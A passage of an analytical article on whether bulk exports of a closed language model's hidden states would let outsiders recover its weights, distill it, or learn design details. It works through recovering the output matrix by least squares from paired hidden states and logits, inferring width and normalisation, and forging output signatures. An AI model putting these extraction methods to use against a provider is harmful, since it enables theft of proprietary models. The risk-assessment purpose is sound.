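# Could bulk export of a closed model's hidden states let outsiders rebuild or copy the model?

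## Hidden states, interpretability research and what providers fear

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, so anyone can run the model and look inside it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface that returns text. Models sold this way are called closed models, and they include the most capable ones on the market.

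A language model computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each stage of its network. These vectors are called hidden states, or activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in understandable terms what a network computes, work mainly with hidden states, but closed models' interfaces do not return them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no closed model whose provider supplies internal states, and none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that gives users the probability of every possible next token.

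The field therefore studies open models, and often weak ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those that appeared after February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Stronger open models existed, so engineering difficulty explains part of this, but researchers could not study the internals of the best closed models at all.

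One remedy is bulk export, in which the provider runs its model over a large body of text and gives outsiders the hidden states for millions or billions of tokens, but not the weights. The worry is that someone could use the hidden states to rebuild the model or train a copy of it. Outsiders can already learn a good deal from the model's text and any probabilities its interface returns, so the relevant risk is what hidden states would let them do beyond that.

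### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same internal structure. To process the token "bank" in the phrase "they sat on the river bank", the model first looks up the token's embedding in a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. The embedding is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, d is 8,192.

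Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. The first is attention. Several attention heads compare the vector for "bank" with the vectors for the tokens before it, take a weighted mixture of information from them, and add the result to the vector, which can now reflect the word "river". The second step is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and another matrix brings the result back to d numbers. The model adds these to the vector as well. If h is the vector on entering the layer, m the vector after attention and h′ the vector on leaving, then, in the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

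m = h + attention(h, and the h of every earlier token)

h′ = m + MLP(m)

Each step adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the steps so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Anyone who has the residual stream from just before and just after an MLP can get the MLP's output by subtraction.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. (Most models also normalise the vector on its way into each attention and MLP step.) The output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the normalised vector into logits, one score for every possible next token:

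logits = output matrix × normalised final hidden state

A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

The MLP step in a layer works on one token's vector at a time, so a single input with its output is a complete example of what the MLP does. The attention step also depends on all the earlier tokens, so an export contains a complete example of it only if it includes the vectors for the whole preceding text.

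### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single entry of a hidden state seldom has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give an approximation x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their SAEs to minimise

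‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

where λ sets how heavily the training punishes extra features. Their dictionaries held between about 16,000 and one million features. Researchers at OpenAI hypothesised in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that faithful descriptions of frontier models would take very large numbers of features.

An SAE needs so many vectors because many features are rare. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the samples are independent, a collection of U vectors misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs on one token in a million, a million vectors miss it 37% of the time and ten million almost never do. Even with ten million, the SAE has only about ten examples to learn the feature's direction and the threshold for switching it on. Each SAE describes the hidden states of one layer, so its vectors must all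 come from that layer. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained separate SAEs for every layer of seven models.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how many distinct vectors are enough to train SAEs on a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the largest runs, they showed every SAE 1.28 billion vectors but varied how many were repeats. For a dictionary of 16,000 features, 20 million distinct vectors gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as 1.28 billion. A dictionary of 128,000 features required 160 million. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If that trend continues and carries over to larger models, neither of which is certain, a million features might take more than a billion distinct vectors. For small dictionaries, at least, researchers could manage with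 far fewer than the billions of vectors they usually request. For 16,000 features, for example, the stored data shrank from about 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes.

An SAE processes each vector separately, so the order of the vectors does not matter for training, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in batches of about a million. To work out what a feature means, though, a researcher needs some hidden states still attached to their text, because the usual method is to collect passages in which the feature is strongly active and look for what they share.

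A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a small number of active features. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise

‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

and the first term cannot even be computed without both vectors for the same token. Shuffling does no harm provided that each input stays with its own output. The purpose is to follow a computation through an MLP, which an SAE cannot show: it describes the vector before and the vector after, and leaves out how the one led to the other. A trained transcoder can stand in for the original MLP while the model runs, at some cost in accuracy. It is in other words already a working copy of one part of the model, a network that approximates the part without having its weights. Here the research product and the thing a provider might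 worry about are the same object, though for a single component.

Cross-layer transcoders need even more data. A feature that the encoder finds at one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so training has to cover every layer at once. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on Qwen3-8B using 3.2 billion tokens, with the MLP input and output at all 36 layers for each token. Storing every vector at 16 bits per number would have taken about 1.9 petabytes.

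The largest open projects worked on a similar scale. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest SAEs, 16 billion for those with a million features and 8 billion for the rest. Even 16 billion may have been too few, since *The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's published scaling rule that a million-feature SAE would need about 60 billion to converge. These figures count training examples, and Koriagin and colleagues' result suggests that many could be repeats. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 22 petabytes of hidden states, which was worthwhile because keeping the vectors for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running the model to produce them again.

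The successor project covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives no token count, although the project largely kept the earlier training method. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes, five times as much as for the earlier project.

### The size of an export, and what size can prove

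A hidden-state vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bytes, so one layer's hidden states over a billion tokens take up about 16.4 terabytes. That is about 117 times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. The export exceeds the size of the weights after about 8.5 million tokens. A collection of 20 million vectors, enough for the smallest dictionary in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, would be more than twice the size of the weights.

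A bulk export can be large enough to hold the information in the model's weights, so its size is no guarantee of safety. A rule limiting outgoing data to less than the size of the model would rule out nearly all of this research. Collecting the vectors is also practical. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that copies internal states out of a model while it runs. The tool slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8%, and live serving at moderate load by about 6% on average.

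However, the comparison doesn't show whether the vectors reveal the weights. Suppose a provider exports the hidden states after layer 40 of an 80-layer model. The model computes those vectors using only the weights in the embedding table and the first 40 layers. The provider could replace every weight in layers 41 to 80 with random numbers, run the same text again, and export exactly the same 16.4 terabytes. The vectors may reveal something about the lower half of the model, but no quantity of them can determine the upper half. Whether an export reveals weights depends on how the exported numbers were computed from them, which varies with the kind of export.

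### Three harms

The most drastic harm is weight reconstruction, in which an outsider recovers the model's parameters or a different set that computes the same function. For example, reordering the neurons of an MLP and rearranging its two matrices to match changes the weights but none of the outputs, so the reordered copy is just as useful in practice.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's text or output probabilities. With exported hidden states, outsiders could also train the student to reproduce those states. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and shape. Distillation would harm the provider if the student reached similar quality at a fraction of the original cost of research and training.

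Disclosure of design means revealing facts such as the model's width, number of layers and kind of normalisation. Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who receives one unaltered residual-stream vector can find the width by counting its entries. Competitors might value such facts, but they are far from enough to reproduce a working model.

People describe both of the first two harms as "copying the model", but a copy has to meet a different standard for each. A student matches its teacher's accuracy when it gets about as many answers right, though the two can still disagree often. If each model answers 90% of a test correctly, they may give different answers on up to 20% of the questions. Matching the function exactly means producing the same logits for every possible input, mistakes included. A competitor who wants a product to sell needs only the accuracy. Someone who wants to search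 offline for inputs that defeat the original model's safeguards has more use for a close functional match, since a trick that works on a loose imitation may fail on the real system. A student's high score is therefore not evidence that anyone has recovered the weights, and distillation may still work even if attempts to recover the weights fail.

### Four kinds of export

"Releasing hidden states" can mean very different things, and the table sets out four cases. It gives the data volume of each for a billion tokens, assuming a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, at 16 bits per number.

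| Export | What the outsider receives | Typical research use | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Shuffled vectors from one middle layer | SAE for that layer | 16.4 terabytes |
| (b) | Final hidden states, each with its logits | Study of how the model forms its predictions | 272 terabytes, of which logits take up 256 |
| (c) | Input and output of one MLP, paired by token | Transcoder for that layer | 32.8 terabytes |
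| (d) | Hidden states from all layers, at all positions of whole texts | Tracing a computation through the network | 1.3 petabytes with one vector per layer |

Export (a) shows an outsider where the vectors lie but not what any component does to them, because the shuffling has removed the links to other layers and to neighbouring tokens. Exports (b) and (c) each show the inputs and outputs of one component. In (b) that component is the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits, and in (c) it is a single MLP. Export (d) shows the inputs and outputs of every layer and keeps the context that attention needs. If it also includes the vectors between attention and MLP, it contains a version of (c) for every layer.

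Here too, the size of an export is a poor measure of its danger. Export (b) is more than eight times the size of (c), but mostly because a list of 128,000 logits is much longer than a hidden state.

### How the concern is stated

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who want outsiders to have more access, state the fear clearly. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they propose a scale of access for independent testers, from black-box (outputs only) through grey-box (a limited view of the internals) to white-box (full use of activations and gradients). A gradient records how a result would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. They write that white-box access carries the greatest security risk, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and could allow a tester to recover internal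 parameters, embedding layers or even weights. For these three possibilities they cite papers from 2018, 2024 and 2021 respectively. They report no experiment of their own and do not estimate how likely such recovery is, and they think safeguards can probably contain the risk.

That passage is about a tester with live access to a model, and it treats activations and gradients together. A bulk export contains no gradients, and its recipient cannot choose new inputs based on earlier answers. Charnock and colleagues do not discuss whether the warning applies to stored activations alone. The specific leak they describe under grey-box access, in which someone discovers a model's width and size, relies on the probabilities of output tokens. If an interface already returns enough of those probabilities, hidden states would add little to that particular risk.

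*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites training costs of tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, which give owners strong reasons to control access to the weights. But no individual provider appears to have explained publicly why it withholds hidden states, or on what terms it might release them in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rivals' attempts to copy its Claude models using what Claude writes. Anthropic attributes one campaign, of over 13 million exchanges, to the Chinese company MiniMax, and says another developer, Moonshot, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

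The closest thing to a collective statement is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists training a student on the teacher's internal activations among the common methods of authorised distillation, which companies do on their own models or on open models whose licences permit it. The industry therefore already regards hidden states as useful for training other models. But the brief's remark is only about distillation, and doesn't support the fear that someone could work out a model's weights from its hidden states.

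## What linear algebra recovers: the output matrix and design details

The output matrix is the easiest part of a transformer to work out from data. Attention and the MLPs are nonlinear, but the output matrix only multiplies and adds. Write W for this matrix, g for the normalised final hidden state and z for the logits. Then

z = Wg

so each logit is a weighted sum of the d entries of g, with one row of W as the weights.

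### What logits reveal on their own

Outsiders have sometimes been able to get logits without any hidden states, so the added risk depends on what logits reveal by themselves. Every logit vector is a combination of the d columns of W. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, a logit vector has 128,000 entries but can vary in only 8,192 independent directions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, state this as a lemma. Let the columns of Q be n logit vectors, and the columns of H the n hidden states behind them. Then Q = WH and

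rank(Q) ≤ d

where the rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. The two sides are equal if W and H both have rank d, which held for all the larger models they tried. An outsider can therefore collect logit vectors until every new one is a combination of the old ones. This happens after d of them, so slightly more than d logit vectors reveal the width.

They do not reveal W itself. Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, in which W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1), and the hidden state (1, 1) gives (1, 2, 2). In both cases the third logit equals the first plus half the second. The same is true of every logit vector this model can produce, so they all lie in one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who sees only logits can find the plane, but many matrices fit it. For example, a matrix with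 the rows (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) produces the same two logit vectors from the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, if S is any invertible d-by-d matrix, then

(WS)(S⁻¹g) = Wg

so the logits cannot distinguish W from WS.

Carlini and colleagues tested both results on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the matrix they recovered differed from the true one by about 0.00005 per entry, compared with 0.02 for random weights. They measured this difference after using the true W, which a real attacker would not have, to choose the S that best lined up the two matrices.

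Normalisation narrows the possibilities because it gives every final hidden state the same length before the learned factors, called the gain, are applied. The states therefore start on a sphere, and a matrix turns a sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a d-dimensional ellipsoid). In the toy model, hidden states of length one would give logits that satisfy z₁² + (z₂/2)² = 1. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that fitting this ellipse reduces the unknown from any invertible change of basis to a rotation.

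Fitting the ellipse is hard for a large model. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted it accurately for a model of width 64. At width 8,192, the ellipse has about 34 million unknowns, and fitting it requires at least as many logit vectors. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Extrapolating from widths of 256 and below, they roughly estimate that the fit would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

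An outsider cannot determine the remaining rotation from logits, however many they collect. Carlini and colleagues prove this by constructing a second transformer from the original. They rotate everything each layer adds to the residual stream, and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. Normalisation does not interfere, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged. The second model has a different output matrix but gives the same logits for every input.

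Interfaces also return less than they used to. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues knew of only one major commercial provider, OpenAI, that still gave access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), and only for a handful of models. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that even without these numbers, the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, is enough to find the width and approximate the subspace. The method treats ranks as if they were logits, and it worked fairly well on Pythia 70M, a small open model. An interface that lets users ban tokens can leak the ranking, since a user can ban the top token, see which comes next, and repeat. But the attack needs long rankings. If the interface reveals no more than the top d tokens, the recovered matrix is further from the true one than a sibling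 model's matrix is, where the sibling was trained on similar data.

### What changes when the hidden states come too

An export of type (b) pairs each logit vector with the hidden state that produced it. This rules out the rotated model, whose hidden states would be different. In the toy example, the state (1, 0) produces the logits (1, 0, 1), which are the first column of W. The state (1, 1) produces (1, 2, 2), the sum of the two columns. Subtracting the first column leaves the second, (0, 2, 1). The rows are then (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), which is the original matrix.

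For a real model the outsider would use least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear formula to data. With the hidden states as the columns of G and the logits as the columns of Z, the solution is

W = ZGᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹

Each row of W is a separate problem with d unknowns, and every token in the export supplies one equation for every row. About d tokens with linearly independent hidden states are therefore enough, and more tokens help average out rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 precedent in which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted a private final layer on top of a public encoder. Because the encoder was public, an attacker could compute the hidden states directly.

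The export might contain log-probabilities instead of logits, and its hidden states might come from just before the final normalisation. The table shows what each combination leaves undetermined in a model of width 8,192.

| What the outsider has | What remains unknown about W | Unknown numbers | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits only, solved as a linear problem | Any invertible change of basis | 67 million | About 8,200 |
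| Logits only, with a fitted ellipse | A rotation, with the gain folded into W | 34 million | About 34 million |
| Log-probabilities and normalised final states | One row vector, common to all rows | 8,192 | About 8,200 |
| Logits and final states from before normalisation | The gain on each column | 8,192 | About 8,200 |
| Logits and normalised final states | Nothing | 0 | About 8,200 |

Log-probabilities lose a little information because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The outsider can subtract the average over all tokens from each log-probability vector, which gives the same result as subtracting the average from the logits. Least squares then returns W with its average row removed. In the toy model the average row is (2/3, 1), and the outsider would get (1/3, −1), (−2/3, 1) and (1/3, 0). Adding any one row vector to all three rows gives a matrix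 that fits equally well and predicts exactly the same probabilities, so the outsider doesn't need the missing row to use the matrix.

With states from before the final normalisation, the outsider must first rescale each vector to the standard length. The model divides each vector by a different number, so the relationship is not linear without this step. Least squares then gives W with each column multiplied by its gain. The model only uses W and the gains as a product, so again nothing useful is missing. For models that add a learned bias after normalising, the outsider also fits a constant term.

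### How precise the answer is

Real models compute with rounded numbers, so the rank can't be read off exactly. Carlini and colleagues look at the singular values, which measure how much a set of vectors varies in each independent direction, and take the width to be the number of values before a sudden drop. GPT-2 Small, an early open model, has a width of 768, but the method gave 757. Higher precision showed that the model uses all 768 directions, about a dozen of them only very weakly. Least squares would have similar trouble, since it can't measure how W responds to a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. But errors in those directions would have little effect on the logits, at least for text like that in the export.

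Compressing the weights does not prevent recovery. Carlini and colleagues reduced a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, and found the same width from the same number of logit vectors. Compression might even help an attacker. They point out that weights stored in 4 or 8 bits can take only a few values, so in principle only one of the candidate matrices WS would consist entirely of permitted values. Finding it from logits alone is a type of problem with no known efficient general solution. An outsider with the hidden states would not need to search for S, and could try rounding each entry of the estimated matrix to the nearest permitted value. If the estimate was accurate enough and the export contained the normalised states and raw logits, this could produce an exact copy of the stored matrix.

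### A billion vectors against 8,200

At a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the output matrix W has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of a 70-billion-parameter model. Around 8,200 pairs of hidden states and logits, or roughly 6,000 words of text, are enough to recover it. The hidden states would take up 134 megabytes and the logits 2.1 gigabytes. The calculation involves about nine trillion multiplications, which a good workstation can do in minutes.

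A quota of a billion vectors therefore cannot protect W, since an outsider needs only about 1/120,000 of that number. Even the 20 million vectors that sufficed for the smallest dictionary in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments are over 2,000 times as many as an outsider needs. A quota small enough to protect W would be too small for training SAEs on the final hidden states.

How much this adds to the risk depends on what the interface already returns. If it returns full logits or log-probabilities, outsiders can already determine W up to an unknown matrix S with 67 million entries, which leaves only about 6% of W's free parameters undetermined. If it returns only text, all of W is new information.

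Exporting the final hidden states without the logits would not protect W if the recipient could get the logits elsewhere. If the public interface returns log-probabilities for the top few tokens, for instance, the recipient could submit the exported text and match the results to the hidden states. The rows for common tokens would soon have enough equations, but those for rare tokens might never have enough. If the exported text is the model's own output, the recipient would not need the interface, because each token is a random draw from probabilities that depend only on W and g. Logistic regression, a standard method for such data, can estimate W from these draws, but the estimate would be rough because a billion tokens would supply only about one draw per unknown.

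An export of type (a), from a middle layer, normally reveals nothing about W, because the model computes those vectors without using W. Models such as GPT-2 are exceptions because they use the same matrix as both the embedding table and the output matrix.

W alone would be of little use to a competitor, because it cannot produce text without the other 98.5% of the model. Carlini and colleagues write that learning this layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences, although they think it might help with other attacks. W is more useful in combination with an export. Anyone who has W can turn each exported final hidden state into a full set of logits, so 16.4 terabytes of hidden states would contain everything in the corresponding 256 terabytes of logits. This ability to recover logits matters much more for distillation than for weight reconstruction.

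### Width, depth and normalisation

Any export of unaltered hidden states reveals the model's width, but logits can reveal it too. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers guessed that the width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up. About 500 bad outputs would account for the gap. Carlini and colleagues found a width that OpenAI confirmed was exact, but they agreed not to publish it.

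Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models of width 4,096 do. Its total parameter count could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. A hidden-state export would reveal the model's width but not its total parameter count.

An export reveals how many layers the model has if it is labelled "layer 40 of 80" or if it includes every layer, as type (d) does. A provider who exports one layer could describe it only as "about halfway", which is probably enough for most SAE research. Removing the labels from an export of every layer would achieve little, because the recipient could still count the layers. The recipient could probably also put them in order, because each layer makes a limited change to the residual stream and neighbouring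 layers should therefore have the most similar vectors.

Width and depth together give a fair estimate of a model's size. In the original transformer design, a layer of width d has four d-by-d attention matrices and two 4d-by-d MLP matrices, or 12d² weights. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of width 8,192, so this formula gives 64 billion weights, not far from the actual 70 billion. The formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models.

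Outsiders cannot read the number of neurons in each MLP directly from residual-stream vectors. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) presents a test for missing neurons in plain networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is a linear function of the neurons in its last hidden layer, so if an attacker has recovered too few of them, no linear formula will fit the output. The test was designed for much simpler networks than transformers.

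An outsider can tell which kind of normalisation a model uses from the geometry of its normalised hidden states. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which only rescales, so its outputs lie on a sphere. LayerNorm, common in older models, first subtracts the average entry from every entry, which confines its outputs to d − 1 dimensions. With a width of three, RMSNorm would produce points on a sphere and LayerNorm points on a circle. The gain and bias stretch and shift these shapes but don't change the number of dimensions. The outsider can therefore subtract the average vector from a collection of normalised states and count the independent directions that remain. There will be d with RMSNorm and d − 1 with LayerNorm. The test doesn't work on residual-stream vectors taken before a normalisation step.

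This test doesn't require hidden states either. Carlini and colleagues ran it on logits and correctly identified LayerNorm in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12B and RMSNorm in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They also found signs of LayerNorm in two closed OpenAI models.

These facts do little to help a competitor build a better model. Developers of open models publish the same details about their own models, so a rival already has plenty of working designs to choose from. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model. The normalisation type is the least useful, since there are only two common options and either works. Size is more sensitive because it affects the cost of running the model, and so the provider's margins. OpenAI still withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report, citing competition and safety.

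### Updates, ancestry and signatures

Two separately trained models will almost never share an output subspace, so the subspace can serve as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues showed this in 2024 with successive saved versions of Pythia 70M. Logits from one version fitted only that version's subspace, not those of the versions saved just before and after it. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that developers use the subspace to prove they own a model, which would only require keeping a copy of the final layer.

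Repeated measurements can also show what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without changing W. If the subspace changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it might also be possible to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank correction to a weight matrix. Detecting it from logits alone is difficult, and they left open how to do so efficiently. With two exports of type (b), one from before the update and one from after, an outsider could easily detect it by recovering both versions of W, subtracting one from the other, and checking the rank of the difference.

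Hidden states would also make it easier to tell whether one model descends from another. The recipient of an export knows the text behind each vector, so they can run a suspected parent model on the same text and compare the hidden states. A model fine-tuned from an open one would probably still have hidden states similar to its parent's. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a more general method that works even if the two models have different widths. It takes hidden states from four depths, multiplies each by the model's own output matrix, and compares the lists of top-ranked tokens. The method requires W, which an export of type (b) supplies.

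Some of this information is available from text alone. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 163 models using only how often each model gave each possible one-token answer. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, which is enough to suggest a model's family but not to confirm it.

A competitor would learn little of value from knowing that a rival has fine-tuned its model instead of retraining it. Revealing the model's ancestry could matter much more to a provider that had built a commercial product on an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. In that case, the original developer and the provider's customers would benefit from the disclosure.

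An export could damage one use of these fingerprints. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the ellipse could authenticate a model's outputs. They tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and found that log-probabilities were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. A provider would share its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful output and the provider denied responsibility, the third party could check whether the output's log-probabilities lay on the provider's ellipse. The scheme depends on outsiders being unable to work out the ellipse, and Finlayson and colleagues rely on the 34 million samples and thousands of years of computing that doing so would take.

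An export of type (b) would remove that protection. An outsider who has W and the gain can compute the ellipse directly, because it is the set of points to which they map the sphere. About 8,200 pairs would be enough to start forging log-probabilities. No provider is known to use such a scheme, so the loss is hypothetical for now, but this is one of the few cases in which hidden states make an infeasible calculation easy.

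The ranking signature that Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues proposed in 2026 might be harder to imitate. It relies on the set of token rankings that a given W can produce, which is extremely sensitive to changes in W. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the full rankings they tested remained possible. An outsider would need to recover W almost perfectly to imitate the signature.

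### Low rank beyond the output matrix

The results so far concern only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern over longer stretches of text. They built a large table. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible continuation followed by one more token, and each entry is the logit of that last token. If the table had low rank, a short list of numbers would linearly summarise everything about a beginning that affects what comes next.

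The table was close to low rank for a range of open models, although the width of W does not require this. The researchers used this structure to generate text from a prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. The results were closer to the true model's than those of several baselines, including an earlier training checkpoint. But to find the right combination, they first had to query the model on the target prompt itself, followed by various other continuations. They expect that a different model could be used for this step, but did not test it.

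This raises the possibility of learning a whole model's behaviour from logits by methods similar to those that recover W. A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), gives an algorithm that does so in reasonable (polynomial) time, provided that the approximation improves quickly enough as the rank increases. Real models fall far short of this condition. The proof requires the error to shrink as a high power of the rank, but in the 1-billion-parameter model tested, it shrank roughly as the rank to the power 0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with 8 million parameters, produced short stories that were readable but confused.

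The algorithm uses logits rather than hidden states, so it does not add to the risk of exporting hidden states. It also has to choose its prompts as it runs, which someone with a fixed collection of stored vectors cannot do.

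## Whether a layer's inputs and outputs determine its weights

Nearly all of a transformer's weights lie outside the output matrix, in the attention and MLP steps. Because these steps are nonlinear, least squares can't recover their weights from inputs and outputs alone. Whether any other method can recover them depends largely on how many nonlinear steps separate consecutive exported vectors.

### Counting equations in a gated MLP

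Most current models use gated MLPs, in which two matrices, not one, expand the vector into neurons. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) gives the formula for SwiGLU, the version in Llama models:

MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the normalised input, G is the gate matrix, U is the up matrix, and D is the down matrix, which brings the result back to d numbers. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The function σ, called SiLU, turns a number a into a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is close to a when a is large and positive, and close to zero when a is large and negative. Each neuron therefore computes two weighted sums of the input, one using weights from G and the other using weights from U, and multiplies the second sum by σ of the first.

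According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each MLP in the 70-billion-parameter model has 28,672 neurons. At a width of 8,192, the three matrices together have

3 × 8,192 × 28,672 = 704,643,072

entries. Every token in an export of type (c) supplies 8,192 equations, one for each number in the MLP's output. The equations equal the unknowns after 86,016 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel and takes up 2.8 gigabytes. A billion tokens would supply more than 11,000 times as many equations as there are unknowns.

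This count doesn't provide a way to solve the equations. With the output matrix, each equation involved a single row of weights, and the weights only appeared multiplied by known numbers. For the MLP, the equation for output i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ σ(gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)

where gⱼ and uⱼ are the rows of G and U for neuron j. Every equation contains all 470 million entries of G and U, multiplied by each other and by entries of D, with some of them inside σ. No known formula gives the solution. An attacker would have to start from a guess and improve it in small steps, and could get stuck at a wrong answer that no small step improves. Much simpler puzzles have the same gap between determining an answer and finding it. Given a long list of large numbers and the total of some of them, a single equation usually settles which ones were added, but no known method finds them quickly for every list.

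The count also assumes that the data carry information about every neuron. If an attacker already knows the whole MLP except for one neuron and subtracts the other neurons' contributions from the output, the remainder for each token is that neuron's column of D multiplied by a single number. The first token where the neuron is active gives the column up to its scale, and each later one adds only one equation about the neuron's 16,384 gate and up weights. The neuron must therefore be noticeably active on about 16,000 tokens. An export of a billion tokens would contain too few such tokens to determine the weights of any neuron active on fewer than one token in 61,000. SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so tokens where the neuron is inactive also carry a little information, but rounding to 16 bits would hide most of it.

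*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs learns nothing until an input falls in that fraction, and the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

### Different weights, same function

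No amount of data can identify the original weights, because many sets of weights compute the same function. In a gated MLP, reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged, and so does multiplying a row of U by a nonzero number c and dividing the matching column of D by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists this rescaling among the exact equivalences of Llama-style layers.

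*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate matrix G, by contrast, cannot be rescaled without changing the function, because doubling the input of SiLU does not double its output (SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(2) is 1.76). Rescaling therefore leaves one free number per neuron, or 28,672 in the whole MLP. Subtracting these from the MLP's 705 million weights lowers the number of tokens needed by less than four.

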